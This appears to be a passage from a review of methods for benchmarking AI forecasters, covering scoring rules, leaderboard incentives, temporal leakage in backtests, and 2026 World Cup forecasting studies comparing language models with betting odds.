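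For comparisons between a team of bots and a team of professionals, Metaculus uses a *head-to-head score*, which is the Peer score with only one opponent:

100 × (ln p for the bots − ln p for the professionals)

Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* describes the accompanying test as equivalent to comparing the two teams' log scores question by question. Zero means equal performance. On questions with a fixed list of outcomes, an average of −20, about what the bots scored in spring 2025, means that they typically gave what happened about 18% less probability than the professionals did. (For example, the bots might say 57% where the professionals say 70%.)

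The timing of a forecast also matters when the event is ongoing. Saying that France is out is easier on the morning of the final than a month earlier. In the bot tournament described in Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024), questions were open for 24 hours and only the last forecast counted. With this kind of *spot score*, everyone has nearly the same news.

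On its main site, Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, which rewards early forecasts and prompt updates. This creates a problem when only one answer can end the question early. For example, a question about whether there will be a new Moon landing before 2030 could resolve "yes" any day, but "no" only at the deadline. If scoring stopped at the landing, forecasters could start near 99% and lower their forecast later, and an early landing would be scored only on the high forecasts. Metaculus removes this incentive by counting each day between an early outcome and the deadline as a zero. In its worked example, starting high would have earned 68 points on average without the zeros, compared with 36 for honest forecasts. With the zeros, starting high earns 48 points on average and honest forecasts earn 56.

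### How many questions a comparison needs

Even a fair score is noisy, so it takes many questions to show that a forecaster beats the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many yes/no questions are needed, assuming that the events are close to coin flips and that forecasts typically differ from the market price by 15 percentage points. A test needs about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 in the Brier score. It needs about 1,400 to detect an advantage of 0.01, because halving the advantage quadruples the number of questions. Many differences between versions of a forecasting system are smaller than 0.01, but they are also less noisy because the versions tend to make similar forecasts.

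These figures assume independent questions. Questions about an ongoing event are often closely linked. If France loses a quarter-final, that settles whether it reaches the semi-final, reaches the final and wins the title, and makes it much less likely that a French player will be top scorer. For n questions whose scores have an average correlation of r, the *effective sample size* is about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

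A set of 100 questions with a correlation of just 0.1 between outcomes provides about as much information as nine independent questions. A difference in scores that looks convincing on 100 questions may therefore reflect a few lucky results. Metaculus gives closely related questions less weight in its tournaments. Li and colleagues compare models only on questions that both answered, which removes one source of noise but doesn't account for the correlation between outcomes.

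### When a bold bet tops the leaderboard

Linked questions also give forecasters a reason to be dishonest. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, in September 2024, must answer many questions about US politics and the economy in 2025. The answers depend heavily on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under either winner and takes a weighted average. A dishonest one could assume that one candidate will win and answer every question on that basis. That forecaster will score very badly if the assumption is wrong, but will probably beat every honest forecaster if it is right.

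In their simplified version, a hidden coin flip decides whether every question in a test has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of coming true. The honest forecast is 50% throughout, with a log score of 0.69, where lower is better. Someone who always says 67% averages 0.64 if the chance is two-thirds and 0.87 if it is one-third, or about 0.75 overall, which is worse than the honest score. But if another entrant always says 33%, one of the two will almost certainly finish first on a long test, and the honest forecaster will come second.

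Proper scores do not prevent this, because they reward honesty only in forecasters who want the best average score, not in those who want to finish first. Sempere and Lawsen criticise tournament prizes for the same reason in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. The problem can also affect comparisons of language models that aren't trying to win, because when many systems with different biases forecast the same events, the top scorer is likely to have had a bias that happened to suit the outcomes.

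Metaculus now divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score. Metaculus says this rule is essentially proper when there are enough independent questions. When questions are linked, squaring could encourage gambling, because an even chance of 0 or 2,000 points earns roughly twice as much prize money on average as a certain 1,000.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own major uncertainties. A system that scored well through a lucky bet on the 2024 election would then need to be lucky again in another period. A test based on the World Cup would have only one such period every four years.

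### Scoring premises

A score based only on probabilities and outcomes can't show whether a forecast came from sound reasoning. A forecast with a false premise can score well by luck, as with Coinbase's alert about Norway. If a model wrongly assumes that an injured striker will play, it will give the team a higher chance of winning. If the team then wins, the model scores better than it would have if it had known about the injury.

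A tester can partly solve this using only the forecast, by adding up the probability that a model gives to outcomes that were already impossible, such as 40% for eliminated teams, and reporting it separately. The log score converts that share into a penalty, as in the four-team example. This method would detect an outdated tournament bracket but not a mistaken injury report, and it doesn't work for yes/no questions that are still open.

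A broader method is to have the model state its premises. A tester could then use what was known at the time to mark each one as true, outdated, invented or impossible to verify, and report the error rate next to the Brier score. A model that selects its own premises can list only safe ones, such as the date, so it would be fairer to ask every model the same factual questions about the current situation before it forecasts. Even then, a model might answer correctly but use different assumptions in its forecast, much as some models in *ViAdminShift* had learned about a reform but still answered from the old map.

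Testers can also score conditional forecasts. If a model forecasts "25% if France is still in", the tester scores the 25% only if France was still in. The model would have to cover enough of the possible conditions, or none of its forecasts might be scored.

ForecastBench and Metaculus score only the probabilities, not the assumptions behind them. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* comes closest to checking those assumptions. It tests WorldFork, a system that splits an event into possible timelines and records the sources and assumptions behind each, so that someone can inspect how it reached a probability. On 24 past events, the branching improved its Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214. The sample is tiny, and a better score does not show that the recorded assumptions were true. False-premise questions, such as those Suzgun and colleagues put to chatbots, test whether a model notices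 a mistake, but the answers are facts rather than forecasts.

### Scoring refusals

Tested rules exist for handling missing forecasts, but each creates its own incentives. The simplest is to leave the question out of that model's score. Li and colleagues did this with answers they could not read as probabilities, so they scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,152 recent questions and most other models on 1,502. This does little harm if the answers are missing at random, but if a model refuses the hardest questions, its average score improves without any gain in skill.

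A default forecast avoids this. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) originally replaced missing forecasts with 50% on questions about data series and with the crowd's forecast on market questions. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some might find the market rule too generous, but they did not want entrants to gain an advantage just by collecting prices from websites. Since most models do worse than the market price, a model could have improved its score by skipping every market question. According to Dominus, the default was 50% by August 2026, and a model had to answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

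In Metaculus tournaments, a missing forecast earns a Peer score of zero, the same as an average competitor's. A below-average bot would therefore score higher by not forecasting. Metaculus ranks bots by total rather than average score, so a good bot loses points by skipping questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus noted two bots whose average scores would have put them in the top five, but one finished 41st because it answered only 51 questions, and the other finished 21st because it answered only 137.

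When an event is under way, a tester who scores refusals as a default forecast must assume which outcomes are still possible. In the four-team example, the tester could treat a refusal as an equal chance for each of the 48 original entrants. The refusal would then score 0.98, slightly worse than the outdated forecast with 40% on one eliminated team, so models would have a reason to guess from old knowledge. If the default is instead an equal chance for each of the four remaining teams, a refusal scores 0.75, the same as the informed forecast, and models get credit for facts they may not have. A tester who wants to know whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge should therefore report refusals separately, along with the score on the questions the models answered.

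## How later information leaks into tests on past events

Researchers can score a backtest immediately, so a developer can compare ten versions of a forecasting system in a day instead of waiting for next year's elections. But a backtest assumes that the forecaster can be limited to what a well-informed person knew at the earlier date.

Leakage breaks that assumption and makes the forecaster look better than it is. Asked to forecast the 2022 World Cup as if it were November 2022, a model whose training ended in mid-2025 may give Argentina a 60% chance of winning because its training data include the result. In live use, the model has no such advantage and its outdated knowledge makes its forecasts worse, so anyone who had seen only the backtest would expect far too much of the live forecast.

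### When the model has already learned the outcome

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* They counted the instruction as successful when it changed the model's answer. It worked for about 82.5% of questions about facts that later changed, such as who is president of the United States, and for about 70% of words with a newer meaning, such as "TikTok", which in 2010 meant only the sound of a clock.

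The success rate fell to 19.2% when a later event that the question didn't mention had affected the outcome. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as planned. If it answers 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic. These questions are the closest to forecasting, because forecasting questions rarely mention the developments that will decide the outcome. Models trained to reason did better on them, and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 51%.

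Better wording helps somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On the same kind of question, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 51% to 66%. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered it to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts. The rates depend heavily on the test. With the plain instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer 57% of the time in this study but only 14% in the earlier one, possibly because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer without the instruction.

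In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 when answering 477 forecasting questions from Metaculus. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before all nine models' training cutoffs and 276 after them. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about equally well on both sets, but it closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, where heavy news coverage may make outcomes harder to suppress.

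One of the older questions was whether a new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100%, citing that year's ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. Most leaks were harder to see. An automated check found no later facts in about 98% of the models' written reasoning, yet the gap remained, so reading the reasoning is a poor way to detect leakage.

Metaculus users found the older questions about as hard as the newer ones, with early forecasts that had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer. But the models also had fresher background knowledge about the older events, so remembered outcomes may not account for the whole gap in the models' performance.

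Training can make a model respect a cutoff date more reliably. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called temporal critique fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 receives a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer, then judges whether the answer uses facts from after that date and explains why. The researchers trained two small Qwen models to write such critiques. When asked about events up to 30 days after a stated date, the 7-billion-parameter model then leaked later information 0.75% of the time, down from 76.75% before training. The 14-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 69.80% to 5.80%. GPT-5.4, which was given an instruction but not this training, leaked later information 22.25% of the time.

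However, this measure counts every correct answer about a later event as a leak, even if the model could have predicted it. GPT-5.4's rate was 50% for events one day after the date and 7% for events 30 days after, a pattern that good short-range forecasting would also produce. A model could also score perfectly by never answering. Writing encyclopedia-style text as of a given date is a task without this problem, and there the share of leaked claims fell much less, from 22% to 14% for the smaller model and from 23% to 12% for the larger. Ding and colleagues did not test probability forecasts, so it is unknown whether the trained models would forecast as if they had never seen the outcomes.

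### Using only events after the cutoff

It is safer to test a model only on events after its training ended. Stated cutoffs can be wrong, so Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a buffer of a few months. The release date is a firmer limit because most developers do not change a model's internal numbers after release, though they may add news to its system prompt.

A buffer after the cutoff uses up much of the period from which a backtest can draw questions. That period is getting shorter because developers are releasing models sooner after their cutoffs and replacing them faster. A test that compares several models on the same questions can use only events after the latest of their cutoffs. The remaining questions are mostly about the next few weeks, and skill at those may not carry over to longer forecasts. If developers updated their models continuously, there might be no period left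 to test.

Training a model to forecast can reintroduce the leak. If the training questions include who won a presidential election, the model also learns something about who won the primaries, so asking it about the primaries afterwards no longer tests its judgement. Developers can put the questions in date order, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the model then learns to forecast only a short way ahead.

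### When search returns later facts

Search results can reveal an outcome that the model itself never learned. Most backtests rely on a search engine's date filter, which is supposed to return only pages from before a given day. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters using Metaculus questions that resolved between 2021 and 2025. For each question, a model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages dated before the question opened. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

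| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages retrieved | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page containing major later information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's grades matched those of human annotators on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were by one grade. Later information leaks more often into searches for older questions, because older pages have had more time to change. On Google, it appeared in 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 27% of those for questions from 2025.

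El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later facts got past the filters:

- A site updates a page without changing its date. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023.
- A page shows links to newer stories. A 2016 article returned for the same question had a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023, which gave away the answer.
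- A page leaves out something it would have included. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. A CNN timeline of the conflict ran to 2025 and listed no war.
- A page gives the wrong date for itself. One page claimed a last update in 2020 but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A second check of the page's own date would not have caught this.

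To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 yes/no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages (0.244). The score was 0.108 with only pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it.

Leaks should inflate an ordinary backtest by less than this difference of 0.134. The researchers chose the 93 questions because each had a page that revealed the answer, while a real forecasting system would retrieve leaking pages mixed with clean ones or might miss them. But if leaks improved the score by 0.134 on 41% of questions, the share found for Google, and had no effect on the rest, the average would still improve by 0.055. That is more than most forecasting systems gain from better search, averaging or training.

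A search engine's ranking can also leak later information, even if every page it returns is genuinely old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Yamal" with results limited to the first half of 2022. The top five results included a fan-forum discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old in Barcelona's youth teams whom few people outside that forum knew. A search for "Wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Google ranks old pages using current information about what became important, so a forecaster can learn which names to take seriously. Removing pages that contain later facts would not solve this. A simpler search method that only matches words would, but it would also find less useful evidence.

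### Frozen archives and filtered search

A tester can save web pages before the outcome and let the forecaster search only those. The company FutureSearch does this in its benchmark Bench to the Future, according to El Lahib and colleagues. The archived pages cannot change, and every forecaster gets the same evidence. However, the benchmark uses live Google results to rank the pages, so the ranking can reveal later information. An archive also contains only what someone thought to save. Once a new model's training data extends past the dates of the archived questions, the tester needs new questions and a new archive.

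OracleProto, the test framework by Ma and colleagues, keeps live search but adds checks against leaks. It tests a model on a question only if the model's cutoff is no later than the day before the question resolves, which is also the last day the search may cover. A second model then reads each search result and removes any that seem to contain later information. This second model receives neither the question nor the answer, so it cannot favour evidence that points to the right outcome.

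Ma and colleagues tested four models on 300 questions with fixed answer options, which resolved between March and September 2026. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how often the models chose correctly, not how good their probabilities were. The models scored 41 to 45 without search, 56 to 61 with date-limited search and the content filter, and 72 to 73 with date-limited search but without the filter. Removing the filter raised scores by 12.65 to 16.35 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test. If two models' published scores come from backtests with different filters, the worse model could easily have the higher score.

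In a separate audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still contained later facts. The filter kept only 40–43% of the results. Some of those it removed were legitimate, such as schedules of future events, so leakage does not explain all of the rise in scores when the filter is removed.

Removing an updated page can also inflate a forecaster's score. Paleka and colleagues point out that the page may have pointed towards the wrong outcome before the update, and a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with that evidence. OracleProto also depends on correct resolution dates. For one question about a race in Monaco, a report of the race had appeared on the last day the search was allowed to cover.

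### Checking the date of each claim

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes TimeSPEC, a system that checks a model's reasoning as well as its search results for later information. The model first searches with a date limit and drafts a forecast with reasons. TimeSPEC splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each one could first have been public knowledge. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed.

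To measure leakage, Zhang and colleagues estimate how much each claim moves the forecast. They do this by repeating the forecast with many different subsets of the claims. The leaked share is

(total influence of the claims that are too recent) / (total influence of all claims)

If three claims move a forecast by 20, 10 and 10 percentage points, and only the 20-point claim is too recent, the leaked share is 50%.

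On 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs, the leaked share with date-limited search alone was 13.1% for Qwen3.5-35B, 8.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. TimeSPEC cut this to 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.8%, while the Brier scores got worse by 0.015, 0.004 and 0.003. The cost was much higher on some other tasks, which the researchers ran with Qwen3.5-35B:

| Task | Date-limited search: score (leaked share) | TimeSPEC: score (leaked share) |
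|---|---|---|
| Ranking US shares by returns from December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Predicting the salaries in basketball players' new contracts | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
| Predicting US Supreme Court rulings | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale. Later information added little to forecasts of court rulings, probably because precedents and arguments are public before the decision. Share returns in early 2020, by contrast, depended on a pandemic that nobody could have foreseen on 1 December 2019.

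TimeSPEC checks only what the model writes, and the model that makes the final forecast has still learned the outcomes in training. The Metaculus experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues showed that a forecast can be suspiciously good even when the written reasoning contains no later information. This may have happened in the share-ranking test, where TimeSPEC scored 0.613 and random rankings would average 0.5. Some of that difference could be real skill, since certain companies hold up better in any crisis, but some could come from what the model learned about the pandemic in training.

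### Questions that give away their own answers

Even a model with no knowledge of later events and no search can sometimes infer the answer to a question from its inclusion in the test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will discover alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer. The answer must be "yes", because "no" could not be known until 2040.

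If a backtest includes only resolved questions, a model can infer some of the answers just from knowing when the researcher compiled it. In 2021, a forecaster might reasonably have wondered whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question is in a test compiled in 2025, the answer must be "no". Similarly, if a researcher collects resolved questions on 6 July 2026, with the World Cup still under way, "Will Brazil win the tournament?" can be among them only if Brazil is already out.

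Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset of Halawi and colleagues could be answered without forecasting, because the fact that they had resolved gave away the answer. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Every question in the set had resolved by January 2024, so the answer had to be yes. In another dataset, PROPHET, the share was at least 10%. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that models exploited these clues. Testers can remove the clues by keeping only questions whose answer would be known by the time of the test, whatever it turned out to be. However, this excludes most long-running questions, and there are already too few of those.

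Questions written from news articles can also give away their answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so a model can guess from the detail alone that the answer is "yes".

To test how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind. The model predated the events and had no search, yet it answered up to 80% of new four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding altered versions of the questions with the opposite answer helps, but the questions remain oddly specific.

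Companies that fail also get less news coverage afterward. In 2024, someone could sensibly have asked what a company's revenue would be in late 2025. If the company closed in early 2025, the correct answer is zero, but someone writing questions from later news would probably not think to ask.

### Estimating how much leakage helped

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, try to correct a score for leakage through training instead of preventing it. They define the inflation of a Brier score, for questions that resolved before the model's cutoff, as

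inflation = (average score using only legitimate information) − (average measured score)

Adding the inflation to the measured score gives the leakage-adjusted score. The inflation is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the model would have done with only legitimate information.

Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and they treat better scores before it as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have learned the outcomes in training. Four of the five still did better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061. Models know more about the background of events close to their cutoff, and this legitimate knowledge produces the same pattern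 of scores as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone, however many, cannot distinguish the two.

Estimating leakage therefore requires information from outside the backtest, such as a known training cutoff date. If legitimate knowledge fades gradually but memory of outcomes stops abruptly at the cutoff, a sudden worsening of scores at that date measures leakage, though only for questions close to it.

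The alternative is to use a comparison model that has not learned any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the comparison model's worsens from 0.17 to 0.20. The inflation is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05, so the tested model's adjusted score before the cutoff is 0.17. This assumes that, without leakage, both models would have worsened by the same amount. A poorly matched comparison model can make leakage appear where there is none. For one Qwen model, a well-matched comparison showed no significant leakage, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when researchers deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

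Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model without leaked information gives an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.36. If a vague memory raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to the truth, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. Leakage helps most on surprising outcomes, because forecasts made without it would have scored worst there.

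To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed for one copy. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The method based on the cutoff date detected the leak, but its estimate of 0.052 was about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model had also become too likely to answer "no" to later questions. This made the drop after the cutoff look larger.

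When applied to commercial models, the methods found one clear sign of leakage. ForecastBench had recorded forecasts from older GPT-5 models before the outcomes existed, and GPT-5.5's advantage over those models fell by 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with two other companies' models gave a smaller, non-significant drop of 0.034. Because the planted test produced an overestimate, simply adding 0.078 to GPT-5.5's backtest scores would be wrong. The researchers found no significant leakage in several other leading models, but their tests would often have missed an effect smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

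### What prospective tests solve

If the tester records forecasts before the outcome exists, the model cannot have learned it, no web page can contain it, and the tester cannot choose questions based on it. However, the results may arrive too late to be useful. If a model makes forecasts in February about the end of the year, its developer may well have replaced it before anyone can score them. Using only questions that resolve quickly gives earlier results, but it covers fewer topics and tests only short-range forecasts.

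Researchers also cannot repeat a prospective test under the same conditions. By the time a new model comes out, the old questions have known answers and the web has changed, so the model must answer different questions. Ma and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell whether a higher score reflects a better model. Prospective tests also do not stop a model from copying human forecasts or betting everything on one uncertain event.

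Even a backtest with no leaked information can hide how much outdated knowledge harms a model's forecasts. Backtests often use events from soon after the cutoff, when the model's knowledge is still fresh, but people may keep using the model for a year or more. Many backtests also state the date in every question, while users asking about a match or an election often leave it out. Stating the date can keep a model from answering with outdated facts, as Phan and Nguyen found with Vietnam's provinces.

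## What the 2026 World Cup tests showed

During the 2026 World Cup, at least six research groups tested language models by recording their forecasts before kickoff. The groups gave the models different amounts of information about the tournament, and no group had more than 104 matches to work with.

### Forecasts with and without search

*LLM-SoccerArena* is the most direct test of what search adds. Schröder and colleagues ran the same models on the same matches with and without it. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes. They made forecasts when the match's stage of the tournament opened, about 24 hours before kickoff and about two hours before. The researchers also varied whether the prompt asked for the most likely score or the probabilities first, but the order made no measurable difference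 to the Brier score. These combinations produced 12 forecasts per model for each match, or 8,736 in all.

A day before kickoff, the closed-book forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.535 and the open-book forecasts 0.512. Giving each result a one-third chance scores 0.667. The difference of 0.023 between the two sets of forecasts has a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.040, so search probably helped, but the true gain could be close to zero. Leaving out any one match gives a difference between 0.021 and 0.025, so no single match accounts for the gain. The gain ranged from about zero for Qwen 3.7 Max to 0.035 for GPT-5.5.

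Forecasting nearer to kickoff helped even less. For forecasts made with search, the score improved by 0.005 between the opening of the stage and the day before the match, and by only 0.002 in the next 22 hours, even though news of injuries and likely line-ups often comes out in that time.

The models did not always search when they could. Schröder and colleagues observed a search in 84.5% of open-book forecasts, and in only 48.4% for the model that searched least. Forecasts without an observed search still count as open-book, so the 0.023 measures the value of offering search, which may be less than the value of using it. Searching more does not guarantee a better forecast, though, since Qwen searched often and its forecasts did not improve.

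Search changed the models' explanations more than their probabilities. In 1,456 short explanations, the open-book models mentioned recent form 68 percentage points more often than the closed-book ones, betting odds 60 points more often, and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often. Generic unsupported claims, such as football clichés, became 18 points less common. Nobody checked whether the facts in the explanations were true, so these results don't show that search reduced false statements. The labelling of unsupported claims is also not very reliable, because the model that did it agreed with a human checker on 83% of texts, which is little better than chance for a category this rare.

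A model can also get current information without searching, if someone collects it first. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems. Before each match, nine received the same package of squads, recent results, statistics, news and odds, while four searched for their own evidence. The paper reports no reliable gain from search. Three models were tested both ways, and each picked the right result 2 to 4 percentage points more often when it searched. However, some requests failed, so the two sets of matches were not identical. Claude Opus 4.7 had 95 valid forecasts with the package and only 58 with search. GPT-5.4 had nearly full coverage both ways, and its gap was about 2 percentage points. Both groups had current information, so the comparison shows only that who collected it made no clear difference.

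There is only weak evidence that the kind of information a model uses affects its forecasts. In *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast the last 56 matches in two roles, one relying on statistics and the other on news. The news role scored 1.07 and the statistics role 1.01 on a scale that gives credit for near misses. Scores on single matches typically varied by more than 0.5, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.06.

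### Why search added so little

A football team's strength changes slowly. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, built a statistical model of Italy's Serie A and tested how quickly to discount old results. The forecasts were best when a result lost half its weight in 347 days, so a match from six months ago still counted about 70% as much as one played today. National teams play less often and choose their squads differently, so the exact figure may not carry over. But six of the seven model versions in *LLM-SoccerArena* date from February to May 2026, so their knowledge of the teams was probably months rather than years old.

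Football results are also so noisy that even the best forecasts are not much better than guessing. On the same 104 matches, guessing scored 0.667 and closing odds, the last prices bookmakers offer before kickoff, scored 0.498. The closed-book forecasts covered 78% of the distance between those two scores, and the open-book forecasts covered 92%. Search improved the score by only 0.023, but that was more than half of the gap between the closed-book forecasts and the closing odds.

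The closed-book prompt named the teams and the stage, so it included some current information about the tournament. A model that gave Spain a 15% chance of the title before the tournament should have raised that to somewhere near 50% when the prompt placed Spain in the final, even without search. The score of 0.535 therefore measures forecasts made with the current matchup but older information about how good the teams are. It doesn't show how well a model forecasts without being told which teams remain.

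None of the six teams tested that case. Those that asked models to predict the champion did so before the opening match, when all 48 entrants still had a chance and no model could have an outdated bracket. The effect of search can be much larger when a model has to find out the current situation for itself, as it was in the AIA Forecaster's live test on prediction markets.

Forecasts made during matches are another sign of how much the state of play matters. For some matches, Wang, Di and colleagues repeatedly gave three models the current minute, score and events, and asked for the final result. The models picked the right result 55–67% of the time just before a recorded change in the score, and 77–79% of the time just after it. A single goal improved the forecasts far more than an extra day of team news did in *LLM-SoccerArena*.

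### Comparing the models with bookmakers

Using odds as a forecast requires converting them into probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.90 on a home win, 3.80 on a draw and 3.80 on an away win, meaning that a winning $1 bet on the home team returns $1.90. Dividing 1 by each number gives 52.6%, 26.3% and 26.3%, which add up to about 105% because they include the bookmaker's margin. Scaling the three figures down so that they total 100% gives 50%, 25% and 25%.

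Schröder and colleagues compared open-book forecasts made two hours before kickoff with forecasts derived from the closing odds of 15 to 25 bookmakers per match. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497, against 0.498 for the odds (lower is better). The interval for Gemini's 0.001 lead runs from −0.006 to 0.008, so this is a tie. The other six models scored worse, with Qwen last at 0.529.

Two other teams found much the same. In *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the similarly named *WorldCupArena*, six models with search each picked one result per match. They received a file on both teams and the bookmaker's handicap line, the head start that would make the two sides roughly equal. On average, the models were right 63.9% of the time. Always picking the team the line favoured would have been right 64.4% of the time, a difference of half a match. The models picked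 that team in 86–90% of matches.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested the ordinary consumer versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all with web search. Their dataset is called WC2026-Agents. No assistant had a better Brier score than the market, but Claude and Grok came within 0.002 of it.

| Study | Measure | Models | Betting market |
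|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.497–0.529 | 0.498 |
| Ding, Guo and Xu | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.471–0.483 | 0.469 |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | Correct results | 61.5–66.3% | 64.4% |
| Wang, Di and colleagues | Correct results | 58.6–70.7% | 65.4% (Polymarket), 68.3% (BetVictor) |
| Varghese and colleagues | Points for three likely scores (higher is better) | 1.01–1.07 | 1.03 |

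The rows are not directly comparable. On the same 104 matches, the market scores 0.498 in one study and 0.469 in another. Schröder and colleagues used closing odds, while Ding, Guo and Xu mostly used opening odds from a single bookmaker. Closing odds reflect more information and should normally do better, so the two studies probably also differ in how they recorded some prices or results. A Claude score of 0.471 in one study is therefore not evidence that Claude beat the closing odds in the other.

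Matching the market's score also does not show that a model has information the market lacks, since a model could match it by copying the odds. Pitcan describes a better test, which is to mix a forecast with the odds in different proportions and see which mixture predicts best. The statistical model of Serie A picked 53.4% of results correctly over 2,660 matches, close to the market's 54.8%, and its home-win probabilities were slightly better calibrated than the market's. Yet the best mixture gave the model a weight of zero, because the odds already contained its information. The same may be true of language models that read the odds before they forecast.

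### Betting against the odds

Ding, Guo and Xu also let each assistant bet up to $100 of virtual money on every match. Returns ranged from a loss of 18% for Claude to a gain of 10% for Grok, even though their Brier scores were practically identical. The difference came from what they bet on, with Claude placing 58% of its bets against the market's favourite and Grok only 5%.

Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 4.75 on an underdog, which implies a 20% chance once the margin is removed. A model that gives the underdog a 25% chance would calculate an expected profit of 0.25 × 4.75 − 1, or 19%. If the market's 20% is right, the bet loses 5% on average. A model whose probabilities are very good overall can still lose money this way, because it bets when its forecast differs from the market's, and those forecasts are the most likely to be wrong. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast and still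 bet against them. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident.

Claude's bets against the favourite lost 24%. According to the study's abstract, such bets lost money for all four assistants, but in its results Grok gained 33% on them. Grok placed only five, too few to conclude much either way.

Betting returns are very noisy. A bet at odds of 3.00 that wins one time in three has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the stake. Over 73 equal bets, the number Claude placed, chance would typically move the average return by about 17 percentage points. Claude's 18% loss is barely more than that. Grok's gain is weak evidence of skill, because staking $100 on the favourite in every match would also have returned 10%. Favourites won more often in this tournament than their odds implied.

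### Agreement between models

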